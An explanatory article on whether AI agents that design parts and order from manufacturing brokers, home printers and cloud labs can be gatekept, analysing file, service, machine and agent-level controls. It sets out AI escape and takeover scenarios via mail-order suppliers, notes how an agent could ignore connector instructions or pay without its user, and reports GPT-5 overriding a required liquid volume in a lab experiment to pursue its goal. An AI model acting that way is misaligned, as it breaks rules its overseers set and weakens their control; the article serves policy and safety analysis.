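# AI agents and on-demand manufacturing: can files, services or machines be gatekept?

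## From design file to finished object, and where an order can be stopped

On-demand manufacturing means making single parts or small batches from design files that customers upload. Customers need only a design file and a means of payment, and they can often order without talking to anyone. Engineers long used such services mainly for prototypes, or when their own workshops were full. Stackpole (2024), in *AM Rides On-Demand Manufacturing Wave*, described manufacturers moving regular production to them as well, after the pandemic showed how easily supply chains break. Ryvid, which makes electric motorcycles, gets more than half the parts for its main model through one such company, Xometry.

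An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools, websites and accounts. An order for a part consists of a file, some form fields and a payment, so an agent can place one, and agents already do. Some laboratories take orders for experiments in much the same way. An agent can therefore get physical things made, and somebody has to decide whether to add checks, and where. This decision predates AI agents. Governments have tried to control files for printable guns since 2013, and synthetic DNA companies were screening their orders even earlier.

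### How the parts get made

3D printing, which the industry calls additive manufacturing, builds an object in thin layers of plastic, resin or metal. The same printer can make a toy and a pump housing on the same day. Greg Paulsen of Xometry gave Stackpole the example of a case for a circuit board. When the board changes, the maker swaps the file and keeps printing, whereas older methods would require setting up production again. That flexibility also matters for control, because new moulds and fixtures cost money and a toolmaker has to look at the drawings. Printing avoids that expense, and no toolmaker sees the design.

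In CNC machining, a computer-controlled machine cuts the part from solid material. It offers a wider choice of materials than printing but needs more handwork, because someone has to clamp the block, choose the cutting tools and often turn the piece over halfway. Harshil Goel, who runs the manufacturing software company Dyndrite, told Stackpole that a part that needs many rounds of retooling is a poor candidate for on-demand production, and so is a printed part that needs a lot of heat treatment and finishing.

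A print farm is a business that runs many 3D printers on customers' jobs, with a few operators loading material and removing finished objects. A broker takes the order, sets the price and passes the job to another shop, and may own no machines. Brokers also send work to one another. The French software company Dassault Systèmes runs an ordering site. According to its customer guide, *3DEXPERIENCE Make*, the site shares uploaded parts with Xometry's American and European services.

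A cloud lab is an automated laboratory whose customers send instructions over the internet and receive data or samples. Robots move liquids and load instruments, while staff handle restocking and repairs. Laboratory work is harder to automate than a production line because most of its tools were designed for human hands. Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science* describes one company, Medra, that builds robots to use such tools, including ordinary pipettes and centrifuges.

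### The route of one bracket

A designer draws an L-shaped aluminium bracket, with four screw holes, that will hold a sensor to a wall. The designer uses a computer-aided design (CAD) program and saves a design file, which describes the bracket's shape. Other software turns that shape into movements for a particular machine, and the term "design file" also covers those machine instructions. The file contains lengths, angles and hole diameters, but normally doesn't mention the sensor or the wall. At this stage, only the designer and any company that stores the designer's files have it. If the designer owns a suitable machine, they can make the bracket themselves, and no outside company receives an order.

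Otherwise the designer uploads the file to a broker such as Xometry. According to Xometry's guide for new customers, the customer opens an account, adds billing details and uploads the file through a web page. The broker then has a name, a way to collect money and the exact shape of the part. Customers can also avoid the website. Add-ins give prices inside several CAD programs, and a large firm can connect its purchasing system to Xometry's.

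Software then reads the geometry, recommends a process and a material, and shows a price. The customer can change the material, finish or quantity, and the price updates at once. The same page has options for paperwork and restrictions, including one for ITAR, the US rules on exporting military goods. The customer decides whether to select the ITAR option, and does not select it for the bracket.

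Next, an automated manufacturability check flags features that a shop would struggle to make. The guide describes no other examination of the shape before payment. Because the check is meant to find out whether a shop can make the part, it will warn about a bracket with a hole too near the edge, but there is no reason for it to flag a well-drawn component of something dangerous.

Payment comes next. Xometry's *Instant Quoting Engine*, a page for British customers, offers PayPal and invoices. Business customers can also apply for credit, which involves a credit review. A payment provider learns who paid whom and how much, but it does not need the drawing. The checkout page also has a button that forwards the quote to a separate purchaser, which companies want because engineers often have no authority to spend money. The button also suits AI agents, which can prepare the whole order and leave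 a person to place it.

After the order is placed, engineers look at the part. Xometry's short introduction calls this a double-check for manufacturability, so its stated purpose is again to make sure the part will come out right. A trained person who sees the shape on a screen can also recognise things the check isn't meant to find, but there is nothing to recognise in the bracket.

The broker then assigns the job to one of the more than 4,500 manufacturers in its network. The shop needs the drawing, the material and the deadline to do the work, but it does not need to know who the buyer is. A machinist clamps the aluminium, runs the program and measures the result, and may change the process along the way. Stackpole warns customers that each manufacturing partner may make such changes, and describes engineers at another service, Protolabs, reviewing a design with the customer so that a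 large metal part would print consistently. People on this route examine parts closely, but they focus on dimensions and surfaces.

Finally, a carrier collects the box and sees its weight and address. Only the broker has had both the customer's identity and the part's shape. But the broker doesn't know what other parts the customer has bought elsewhere, or what the bracket is for unless the customer said so.

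### Where a control can go

A file-level control is a rule against publishing, sharing or holding certain design files. It applies before anyone places an order, so it is the only legal control that reaches a designer with a machine at home before the machine starts. To be effective, it has to reach every copy of a file.

In a service-level control, the company that receives an order checks the customer, the item or both. In the bracket example, the broker is well placed to do this because it has information about both. A shop later in the supply chain could check only the item.

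A machine-level control is a check built into the fabricating machine that can refuse a job. It works anywhere, including in a home, as long as the owner leaves it in place. The machine receives less information about the job than a broker does, often only a list of movements.

An agent-level control is a limit on what the AI agent will do or may buy. The developer can train the model to refuse some requests, the operator running the agent can restrict its tools, and a payment provider can cap its spending. These limits don't stop a person from placing the order by hand.

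Whether any of these controls works depends on its aim. A control may prevent the object from being made. It may only make the process more expensive, slower or more difficult, so that fewer people succeed. Or it may leave a record that doesn't stop the order but lets an investigator find the buyer afterwards. Critics tend to judge a control by whether it prevents the object from being made, while defenders often have one of the weaker aims in mind, so they can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the control works.

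The DNA trade shows that an incomplete control can be worth having. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that about 80% of commercial providers would have to screen orders before the risk fell meaningfully. On this account, full coverage is unnecessary if would-be attackers cannot tell which providers screen, because they may then be deterred, refused or noticed. But IFP also points out that a small number of companies in a few countries make most complex synthetic genes. Bracket production is not concentrated in this way, since a single broker can draw on thousands of shops and brackets can also be made on private printers.

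Every check also has a false-positive rate, the share of harmless orders or jobs that it wrongly flags. Even a low rate can make a check impractical when harmful orders are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a broker receives a million orders a year, ten of them harmful, and that its check catches all ten but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Staff would have to examine about 10,010 orders, of which only about one in a thousand would be harmful. A company with thin margins will not keep paying for those reviews for long, and people who see a thousand false alarms for each real one stop looking carefully.

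### Two different threats

A person may use an agent to obtain something harmful, or an agent may order things in pursuit of an aim that nobody gave it. Researchers on AI risk usually treat these cases separately. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), for instance, separates chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers from loss of control over AI, and describes each risk by several features, including its intent and the entity behind it.

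Most existing controls are designed to deter people with bad intentions. A law against possessing a file works because people fear punishment, and an identity check works because they do not like to leave their names. An agent makes such a person more capable, perhaps much more capable, by supplying patience and engineering skill they lack. If the model refuses, the person can try another model or place the order alone.

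A ban on files binds the websites and people an agent would get them from, but it does not deter the agent itself, which no court can jail. An identity check at the broker gives the name of the account holder, who may be honest and unaware of what the software is doing. Trained refusals are also weak here, because if the model has acquired an aim that nobody intended, its training has already failed in at least one respect. Limits outside the model look more reliable. A spending cap works whatever the agent's aim, and so does a rule that a human must approve each purchase, provided the human reads what they approve.

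Checks on the item, whether at the service or in the machine, do not depend on who is ordering, because a forbidden part has the same shape whether a criminal or a malfunctioning agent ordered it. Records also help against both threats. Police can use them to find the person behind an order, and an operator can use them to notice that an agent has been buying things it had no reason to buy.

People can misuse existing kinds of AI, but the threat of losing control of AI is more disputed. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would need to get much better at long-term planning, hiding what they do and gaining access to real-world systems, among other things. Axios also reports recent cases of agents acting autonomously and maliciously. Those cases fall far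 short of a takeover, but even an agent that poses no threat to humanity could place an order that nobody wanted.

### The mail-order scenario

The idea that an AI without a body could act through mail-order services goes back at least to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk. In a draft chapter for the essay collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky (2006) described an AI far more intelligent than any human, with only an internet connection. It orders custom biological material from commercial laboratories, gets an unsuspecting person to do the handwork, and uses the product to make better tools, until it no longer needs human industry. Yudkowsky imagined the early stages taking about a week, and said the whole scenario was his own speculation.

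Yudkowsky thought that people underrate intelligence as a physical force because they picture a clever professor, who is no match for a gun, and overlook that intelligence produced guns. He also compared the AI to a hacker who takes over a computer by combining several small flaws. No single flaw is enough, and if one path closes, the hacker looks for another. If he is right, a check at one company or on one kind of product would provide little protection against such an AI.

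Yudkowsky made the claim more generally in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across the board. According to a later edition hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, a sufficiently powerful mind could get free of human infrastructure through "any medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence". Mail order is his usual example, and he offers it as a lower bound, since a smarter planner would presumably find something better. This makes the argument hard to refute by finding fault with the example, but also hard to test.

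The usual objection is that physical work is slow, goes wrong and depends on people. A two-day delivery takes two days no matter how fast the customer thinks. First versions of parts often do not fit, and experiments fail for reasons that no manual covers. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, which generally predicts that AI will transform industry, acknowledges that some kinds of technical progress have to wait for the physical infrastructure to run experiments.

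In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, gave one of the more careful recent analyses of whether AI could cause human extinction. His team started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to human survival, and tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change. They could not rule out extinction, but found that it would be very hard to bring about. An AI would have to acquire the goal of causing extinction, gain control of the key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and then keep going after the people who supported it were gone.

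*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that Vermeer used the wrong test, because an AI could take control without first killing everyone. Conquerors rarely kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. Once in control, an AI could take its time killing everyone else. It would not need robots either, since it could steal money online and hire people. The group admits that all this is speculative, and one reader's complaint that it offered no concrete plan to set against RAND's analysis seems fair. But the point about hiring is a good one, because it relies only on things that already exist.

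*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds to the objection about slowness. The best guess of Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares is that the hard part of a new technology is mostly thinking, and that the testing won't take very long. They also say that the takeover story in their book does not involve such technology, so finding the mail-order scenario far-fetched is not enough to refute their argument.

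In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR argues that AI systems able to sustain themselves without any humans are nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks they may never come. They disagree about robots and about how much of industry depends on tacit knowledge, which workers have but nobody has written down.

That date matters less for controlling orders than it might seem, because Vermeer's question was about extinction. An AI could fail to cause extinction and still obtain something dangerous by post. Until AI has its own factories, it has to use other people's. Yudkowsky's scenario relies on a commercial supplier and a hired person, just as the bracket order relies on a broker and a machinist. Any of these people could ask a question or turn the job down. The scenario requires that none of them does, and nearly every bracket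 is made without anyone questioning or refusing the order.

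## AI agents that design parts and order them

An AI agent can order the bracket by uploading the file and filling in the form on a broker's website, as a person would, or by using a connector. A connector is software that lets an agent call an outside service directly. Connectors often follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Under MCP, the company that runs a service publishes a list of tools, each with a name and a description in plain English. The model reads the descriptions, picks a tool, fills in the details and gets a result back as text. Connectors should make ordering more dependable than using a website, because web pages change often and are designed for people.

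### From a file to a payment link

The Agent Fabrication Network works much like a broker, passing agents' orders to outside makers. Drio's *Agent Fabrication Network (UFP) MCP server*, a July 2026 entry in a directory of connectors, reproduces the descriptions of the network's ten tools. These are a vendor's descriptions of its own product, which is at version 0.1.0, and they don't include the number of orders placed. But agents read the same text when they use the connector, so it is good evidence of the instructions they receive from the network.

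The first tool gets a quote. To price the bracket, the agent submits a design file, either supplied by the user or made by the agent, or a public web address for the file. The network offers 3D printing, CNC machining, sheet metal and stickers. If the user provides a file and asks for a price without naming a process, the agent can let the network choose one. The agent gets back a ranked list of offers from different makers, with prices, delivery estimates and preview images. The network compares this list to Google Flights' list of flights.

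A repeat order needs no file. The network stores each design under a part number, and an agent that submits the number gets new prices from all the current makers. If the owner has locked the part, the agent also needs a key from the owner's share link. People can therefore share a part by sending a short code instead of the file. A rule against sharing design files may not cover this. But the design stays on one company's server, where the company can examine or delete it far more easily than anyone could find copies across the internet.

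The agent can then refine the quote by adding a delivery postcode, a deadline, a budget, a country the part must ship from, or a requirement that the part survive outdoors or be safe with food. It can change the material, colour or quantity, and the makers' prices update. It can keep up to four versions side by side so that the user can compare, for example, aluminium with steel. Another tool waits up to about 40 seconds for makers that are slow to answer. A guide to materials lists their weaknesses first. The network restricts the guide to facts and doesn't assure users that a material is safe or suitable for a particular use, so the agent or its user has to judge that.

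A requirement such as food safety reveals a little about a part's purpose, but the agent may know much more because the user has probably told it what the part is for. An agent can therefore notice a dangerous request more easily than a broker can, at least when the user is candid.

When the user has picked an offer and a shipping speed, the agent creates the checkout. The tool returns a link to a payment page, which the agent gives to the user. The network tells agents not to ask for the user's address first, because the payment page collects it along with the user's email. Once the user has paid, the network places the order with the maker, and neither the user nor the agent has to do anything more.

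A person who wants something harmful will pay, though the payment page records an email address and a delivery address. If an agent orders something nobody asked for, the user receives a payment link for an unfamiliar item and can ignore it. But a user who has already paid for thirty orders of screws and brackets may well pay for the next one without opening the preview. If the operator also gives the agent a browser and a payment card, the agent may be able to pay without the user.

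After the sale, the agent can track the order and look up old ones, so a user can ask about "my sticker order" without giving a number. If the maker has a question, the agent sees it when it checks the order's status, and sends the user's answer through another tool. The network removes the user's contact details and any links from the answer, then relays it to the maker as plain text from the network's own account. This presumably protects customers' privacy and keeps makers from luring customers away, as it does in many online marketplaces. A maker that ships directly would still need the buyer's address, but a machinist who wonders what a part is for cannot use this channel to get the buyer's phone number. The machinist's question goes to the network and then to an AI agent, which may also write the answer.

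The network instructs agents to confirm the answer with the user before sending it. For reviews, it tells them to turn a complaint such as "the cut was sloppy" into star ratings and show the user a draft. These safeguards are weaker than the payment page. The network places no order until someone has paid, but it relies on the model to confirm with the user, and the maker has no obvious way to find out whether it did. Another of the ten tools is for the network's own price display, and its description includes an instruction never to call it. A well-behaved model will probably follow all of these instructions, but an agent with an aim of its own is the most likely to ignore them.

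None of the ten tool descriptions mentions items that the network refuses to make. The network may well have such a rule, since companies usually put them in their terms of service, and each maker can also turn down jobs, such as gun parts, under its own policy. But an agent that relies on the tool descriptions won't learn of any of these rules before it asks for a price.

### One tool for the home printer and the outside service

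The Agent Fabrication Network connects agents only to companies, while Kiln, another piece of software for agents, also connects them to the user's own printers. An agent can use Kiln to run several common kinds of 3D printer, over the local network or in some cases through the manufacturer's cloud. The agent can also get quotes, place orders and track them through Craftcloud, which offers more than 150 print services. It uses the same tools for both, so when the local printer is busy it can send the job to an outside service without starting again.

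According to its documentation, Kiln has no marketplace or manufacturing network of its own. It links to other companies' print services, which the documentation recommends for overflow and special materials. It also links to marketplaces where people publish designs, so an agent may not need to design anything. Having several routes weakens any control that covers only one. A print service or a printer can check the jobs it receives but has no information about the rest. Kiln handles the jobs on every route, so it would be a natural place for a check.

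Kiln's package page advertises safety features, including checks before a print starts, temperature limits and validation of G-code, the list of movements that a printer follows. As described, these protect the printer and the print. Authentication, which would establish who is giving the commands, is optional. The page also advertises a feedback loop in which failed prints improve later AI-generated designs. The vendor gives no measurements to support this claim, but it bears on the objection that physical work is slow because first versions often don't fit. If the loop works, an agent could go through many failed versions without a person's help, although each print would take just as long.

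An agent must be able to see failed prints to learn from them. OctoEverywhere's *MCP Server For 3D Printing* describes a connector that gives agents the progress of each print, live pictures from the printer's webcam, and some control over the machine. Somebody still has to load the plastic and remove the finished object, unless the printer has equipment for that.

The number of connectors is a poor measure of how much agents can get made. Drio's *OpenFab MCP server*, for example, has tools to request and refine a quote, much like the Agent Fabrication Network's entry, but it is an experimental sandbox whose quotes aren't binding. Its developer labels it "Not a real supplier." Some established companies are moving more slowly. In August 2026 Fractory, which sells metal fabrication, was building a connector and had opened a waitlist. To join, customers first talked with the company about how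 they work and where AI agents fit in. Fractory's stated reason is to build something customers will want, but the conversations also give it a chance to know its first agent-using customers before their agents can order anything.

### Teaching a model to draw a part

A person who cannot use CAD software used to need an engineer, or a file that an engineer had already made. AI models are removing that need. *AI CAD Models Approach 100% Accuracy on BenchCAD Benchmark* (Stevenson, 2026), by the founder of the 3D-printing news site Fabbaloo, describes two generations of tools. The first generated shapes from pictures. These shapes could look good, but their dimensions were wrong, so they were useless as mechanical parts. The newer tools produce the steps that build an object in a CAD program. For a bracket, the steps might be to draw an L, give it a width and cut four holes at stated positions.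 Each step contains exact numbers, so if one hole is in the wrong place, the model can move it without changing anything else.

BenchCAD, a set of tests for AI models, measures this skill. The first version contains 17,900 parts from 106 families and sets four tasks. Its scoring divides space into small cubes, called voxels. The score is the number of cubes that both the model's part and the correct part fill, divided by the number that at least one of them fills, a ratio known as intersection over union. A perfect copy scores 1, and parts that don't overlap score 0. Because the comparison is geometric, no AI model has to judge the result.

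A part can score high on this kind of measure and still have a serious fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bracket contains 25,000 cubic millimetres of aluminium before drilling, and that each of its four screw holes removes about 98. The model puts one hole in entirely the wrong place and gets everything else right. Its part and the correct one share about 24,509 cubic millimetres and together cover about 24,705, so the score is 0.992, even though one of the screws will not go in.

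According to Stevenson's headline, models were close to full marks on BenchCAD by September 2026. Its developers had been preparing a harder version 2.0 since at least July, in which models use tools, see what their programs produce and revise the result over several rounds, which is closer to how an engineer works. Version 2.0 tests whether a model can rebuild parts and assemblies in three dimensions and identify the connections on a printed circuit board (PCB), the board that holds and connects a device's electronic components. Each task has a known answer, and the tests don't measure whether a model can decide what is worth making or find out whether a particular factory could make it.

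### OpenAI's device

On 3 November 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published *Accelerating engineering for the physical world*, about how its models help engineers design, simulate and build physical products. Its main example is a device for talking to Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI wanted to know whether its model GPT-6 Astra could create a device without any person directly changing the design.

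凤凰网's *OpenAI用GPT-6 Astra一周从零设计出可对话Codex的硬件设备* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix, describes the work Astra did on the device. OpenAI used the model to work out what the device should do. For its appearance, Astra drew on games, toys and an earlier product that OpenAI had made with the company Work Louder. It designed the case and the internal structure that holds the components, chose the electronic components, and laid out the circuit board to fit the case. It then designed the user interface and wrote both the firmware, which runs on the device, and the code that connects the device to Codex.

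These jobs constrain one another. A bigger component may need a bigger board, which may no longer fit the case, and moving a button on the outside means moving a switch on the inside. In a company, different specialists would normally do these jobs and spend a good deal of time coordinating their work. Astra did all of them, so the device is a better test of design than separate parts would be.

Two members of OpenAI's hardware team ran the project on the side and had a design in less than a week. A contract manufacturer, which makes products to other companies' designs, then produced a small batch of prototypes in less than a month. The two employees presumably told Astra what they wanted and judged what it produced, even if they never edited a drawing. They also worked for a company with a hardware department and had a manufacturer willing to take the job, so someone outside OpenAI using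 the same model might have needed longer.

The design still needed several rounds of review and revision before mass production, because Astra had not always allowed for tolerances, the details of assembly or what the manufacturer's equipment could do. A tolerance is the amount by which a dimension may vary. If a lid comes out slightly too large and its case does not, the lid may not close. Experienced engineers learn about such problems from parts that came back wrong, and machinists point them out over the phone.

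OpenAI also reported that its hardware team's use of models, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), had grown 23-fold since February. The team uses AI for CAD models, manufacturing drawings, simulations and design reviews. The growth shows that engineers are using the models much more, but it is a poor measure of how much engineering gets done, because failed attempts also use tokens.

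On BenchCAD 2.0, GPT-6 Astra scored an average of 0.594 at its highest reasoning setting. A newer internal model scored 0.875, but OpenAI gave no details about it. If both figures are right, Astra, which designed a working prototype, was already well behind OpenAI's internal model when the company announced the device. The scores are averages across different tasks, so 0.594 does not mean that about 59% of Astra's parts would work.

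### Other models and other designers

Six days later, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic published *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026). Anthropic had asked its model Claude to design a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet, and reported that the prototypes worked without any fixes to their circuitry. It had begun such tests a little over a year earlier with Diode Computers, which designs and makes circuit boards. Back then, the two companies trained Claude on simple tasks, such as reading a chip's datasheet and working out which other parts the chip needs. Models at the time could not reliably lay out a board.

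Stevenson (2026) reports in *BenchCAD’s Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future* that the newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, also designed enclosures for 3D printing. It kept track of the gaps between parts, the position of the antenna and the fit between board and enclosure. On version 2.1 of BenchCAD, whose core test has 100 test cases covering six tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 0.835 running in Anthropic's software, Claude Code. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had scored 0.444 in the same setup. With BenchCAD's standard software, Fable 5.2 scored 0.754.

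BenchCAD's developers warn against directly comparing scores from versions 2.0 and 2.1, or from different software setups, so Anthropic's 0.835 should not be ranked against OpenAI's 0.875. Anthropic's rise from 0.444 to 0.835 is more informative because the test and setup were the same. Stevenson attributes it to better geometric reasoning and to the model's ability to inspect its work, discard a failing layout and start again. He expects designing brackets, adapters and replacement parts to become routine for AI. He also thinks the idea of AI-designed machines within a year no longer sounds ridiculous, though he grants that benchmark scores don't prove it will happen.

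People outside these companies can use the same abilities. In late November, a hobbyist musician named Svensson described one such project in *Eurorack wavetable polysynth designed by Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). Svensson wanted a particular synthesizer module that was always out of stock, and asked Fable 5.2 to design a replacement. In a one-paragraph prompt, Svensson requested a display, a filter and perhaps some reverb, and materials that are easy to get, so that a circuit-board manufacturer could in theory make the module. Claude completed the design after what Svensson calls "a bit of back and forth". As human hobbyists do, it used a small audio computer that anyone can buy, so it didn't have to design the hardest part of the electronics.

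### Where a person is still needed

If these systems were combined, an agent could turn a vague request into a drawing, choose the material and process, compare manufacturers, prepare the order and track it until delivery. If the user had a 3D printer at home, the agent could also start the print. Workers at other companies would still clamp the metal, assemble the boards and pack the box, because this work is not yet fully automated.

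On the buyer's side, the Agent Fabrication Network deliberately keeps a person at the payment page and, less firmly, in the exchange of messages with the maker. An agent that can design a speakerphone could also fill in an address and a card number, which is much easier, so the network could let agents pay if it chose to.

Other people are involved because the models still make mistakes, as in the review rounds on OpenAI's device. 郑 (2026) points out in *91% ≈ 0%？*, a report on a Google study of engineering agents, that the mistakes are more serious in larger projects. In that study, 41.3% of the design items passed a safety threshold, and the agents struggled most where one requirement affected another. In the article's example, a cable tray runs through a fire pipe in the ceiling of a machine room, so nobody can build from the design even if its dozens of pages of calculations are correct.

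A building tolerates much less error than a bracket, though. Someone who wants one working object does not need a design fit for mass production, and can accept a lid that needs filing. OpenAI had its prototypes before anyone had finished the reviews. The remaining errors are therefore a bigger obstacle to a company that wants to sell ten thousand devices than to a person who wants just one, which is usually enough for misuse.

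The engineers who correct these errors could also notice a dangerous part, just as a broker's engineers could. As models improve, companies will need fewer of these reviews and will have commercial reasons to drop them, perhaps without anyone considering that the reviews were also a safeguard. Companies can keep the payment step for as long as they want, but it leaves the decision to the customer, who may not be able to read a drawing and, in a case of deliberate misuse, wants the dangerous part.

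## AI models running experiments in remote laboratories

An order to a cloud lab contains a procedure: which liquids to mix, how much of each, how long to keep them warm and what to measure afterwards. The customer may want only the measurements, in which case the lab ships nothing. A broker's engineer reviewing an order for a bracket can look at the part's shape, but someone reviewing an experiment has to work out from the steps what the customer is trying to make or find out.

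Cloud lab customers submit their procedures as code, according to *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a review of automated research. Language models are good at writing code, and researchers have been connecting them to laboratories since at least 2023.

### Coscientist

*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) described Coscientist, a system that used OpenAI's GPT-4 as its planner. GPT-4 received a request in plain English and could respond with commands to search the web, run calculations, look up the documentation for laboratory equipment, or start an experiment.

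One test was run at Emerald Cloud Lab, a commercial laboratory in South San Francisco. Emerald has its own programming language, which GPT-4 had not learned, so the researchers gave Coscientist the documentation. Coscientist picked a suitable function and wrote a valid command for analysing a caffeine sample, and Emerald's software filled in the remaining settings. The command ran, but an air bubble entered the instrument along with the sample. A chemist at the bench might have caught the error, which Boiko and colleagues took as a sign that cloud labs need automated quality control.

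The more ambitious chemistry used a small robot that moves liquids between wells. Coscientist had to carry out two standard reactions, and the robot's stock included more ingredients than either needed. Coscientist read about the reactions online, chose the ingredients, calculated the volumes and wrote the robot's program. It got the name of one command wrong, consulted the documentation and corrected the program, which then ran. Measurements showed the expected product in both cases. People moved the plates by hand but made no decisions about the experiment. In an easier puzzle, Coscientist had to work out which wells held red, yellow and blue liquid, and it succeeded only after people gave it a hint to think about how colours absorb light.

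An agent can run a robot like this one without a cloud lab, just as it can run a 3D printer at home without a broker.

### GPT-5 and the price of a protein

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins outside living cells. Laboratory staff break cells open, keep their protein-making machinery, and add DNA that encodes the protein they want, along with salts, sugars and other ingredients. The ingredients affect one another, so good recipes are hard to find. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had GPT-5 look for cheaper recipes at Ginkgo's cloud lab in Boston.

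GPT-5 designed the experiments in batches. Each plastic plate had 384 tiny wells, which held four copies of each of 78 recipes, plus standards and controls. Software checked the designs and turned them into instructions for Ginkgo's robots. The robots dispensed the liquids, kept the plates warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured how brightly each well glowed. The test protein is fluorescent, so a brighter well contains more of it. GPT-5 then received the results, wrote a notebook entry with its observations and hypotheses, and designed the next batch.

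The work took six months. OpenAI's February announcement, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), gives more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates over six rounds. Smith and colleagues count 29,527 recipes on 480 plates in those rounds, so OpenAI's figures seem to include other tests.

The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best published recipe's $698. It was cheaper because each litre of the mixture cost about 23% less (roughly $1,283 instead of $1,676) and yielded 27% more protein (3.04 grams instead of 2.39).

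GPT-5 was only partly responsible for this. Cell extract and DNA accounted for more than 90% of the earlier recipe's cost, and Ginkgo's procedure fixed both at lower amounts than that recipe used, so much of the saving per litre came from settings that people chose. After the third round, staff also improved the extract and the DNA, and gave GPT-5 a web browser, a computer and the paper that described the earlier recipe. Results improved sharply in the next round, but the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes. GPT-5 still had to get more protein out of a mixture with less of the expensive ingredients. Before seeing the paper, it had also suggested several of the cheap ingredients that made the earlier recipe work.

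The $422 figure comes from tests that people did by hand in small tubes. In the robots' plates, the same recipe yielded only about a tenth as much protein per litre. When the team tried another of the new recipes on twelve other proteins, only six reached a level visible in a standard laboratory test. GPT-5 had found a cheaper way to make one protein, and a different protein may need another search.

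Before each run, the software checked GPT-5's design against a strict template that specified the plate's layout, the controls, the number of repeats, the available ingredients and the permitted volumes. Because some designs failed, GPT-5 produced twice as many as the team needed. Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental flaws. In one, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly, which left only two sugars in each well. In the other, it overrode the required amount of one liquid to make room for more of the others, which overfilled the wells. This was harmless, and the team closed the gap in the software's checks, but it is a small example of a model pursuing its assigned goal by breaking a rule that the software did not enforce.

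People prepared the liquids, loaded and unloaded the machines, and did a good deal of troubleshooting. GPT-5 wrote in early notebook entries that wells with the same recipe gave very different results, so Ginkgo's staff changed some of the stock solutions and tested them by hand. When GPT-5 proposed more than 20 new ingredients, staff bought those that were available for sale. OpenAI acknowledged that the work needed experienced operators. It also said that a model able to improve laboratory procedures may have implications for biosecurity, which it assesses under its own safety framework.

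### Who gets to use a cloud lab

Governments were thinking about cloud labs, where robots do laboratory work for distant customers, well before AI models could use them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) reported on a closed meeting in Paris of the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls to prevent the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The delegates held plastic pipettes and imagined moving small amounts of liquid by hand. Nobody planned to restrict pipettes, but the delegates had to decide what to do about labs where robots do the same work.

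*Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) describes how customers use a remote lab. A new customer generally creates a profile with personal information, a company or university affiliation, and payment details. The customer then plans the experiment in the lab's software and either sends in samples or uses materials the lab has in stock. Many labs show results almost as they come in and let the customer change the instructions during the run. At the end, the customer downloads the data, and the lab may ship back whatever the experiment produced.

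The lab therefore has a name, an affiliation and a full written procedure, which is more than a parts broker usually has. According to Softnews, in what appears to be a reworked Guardian article, cloud labs say they review all planned experiments and can reject any that look illegal or dangerous. They also argue that monitoring is easier than in an ordinary laboratory because software records everything. That seems right, though the records help only if someone checks them. But the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that most cloud labs screen orders for malicious activity and some do not (CNAS, 2024), which suggests that each company was deciding for itself.

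AI also makes it harder to review each experiment. Reviewing each of the 29,527 recipes in the Ginkgo experiment for one minute would take a person about 490 hours, or twelve weeks of full-time work. A lab would more likely approve the project once and then rely on software to keep the agent within the approved limits. The template in Boston limited the agent in this way, although its purpose was to prevent wasted plates.

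Export law is the main legal constraint that Brockmann and colleagues examine. A customer who sends a listed pathogen, toxin or chemical to a lab in another country may need a licence, and so may a lab that sends one back. Unlisted materials can also require a licence if the sender knows, or the authorities have warned, that they may be for a weapons programme. Technical information can require one too, but the code for an experiment is unlikely to count as controlled information, and the results may be exempt as basic research. If the customer and the lab are in the same country, they generally don't need an export licence.

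American rules on synthetic DNA also affect cloud labs. The Center for Health Security's (2025) guide for DNA buyers includes a note for cloud labs, which may need to order DNA for their customers' experiments. The DNA company's customer is then the lab, and the lab may be the only one that knows who the experiment is for.

How much this matters depends partly on how many cloud labs there are. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people have exaggerated the number and warns against raising false alarms. Brockmann and colleagues name the United States and Britain as the first countries with cloud labs, followed by China, Canada and Singapore, and say that the number of facilities appears to be limited. Their sources on where the labs are include an April 2025 RAND study, *Documenting cloud labs and examining how remotely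 operated automated laboratories could enable bad actors*. As with gene synthesis, a small number of companies would be easier to supervise than thousands of machine shops.

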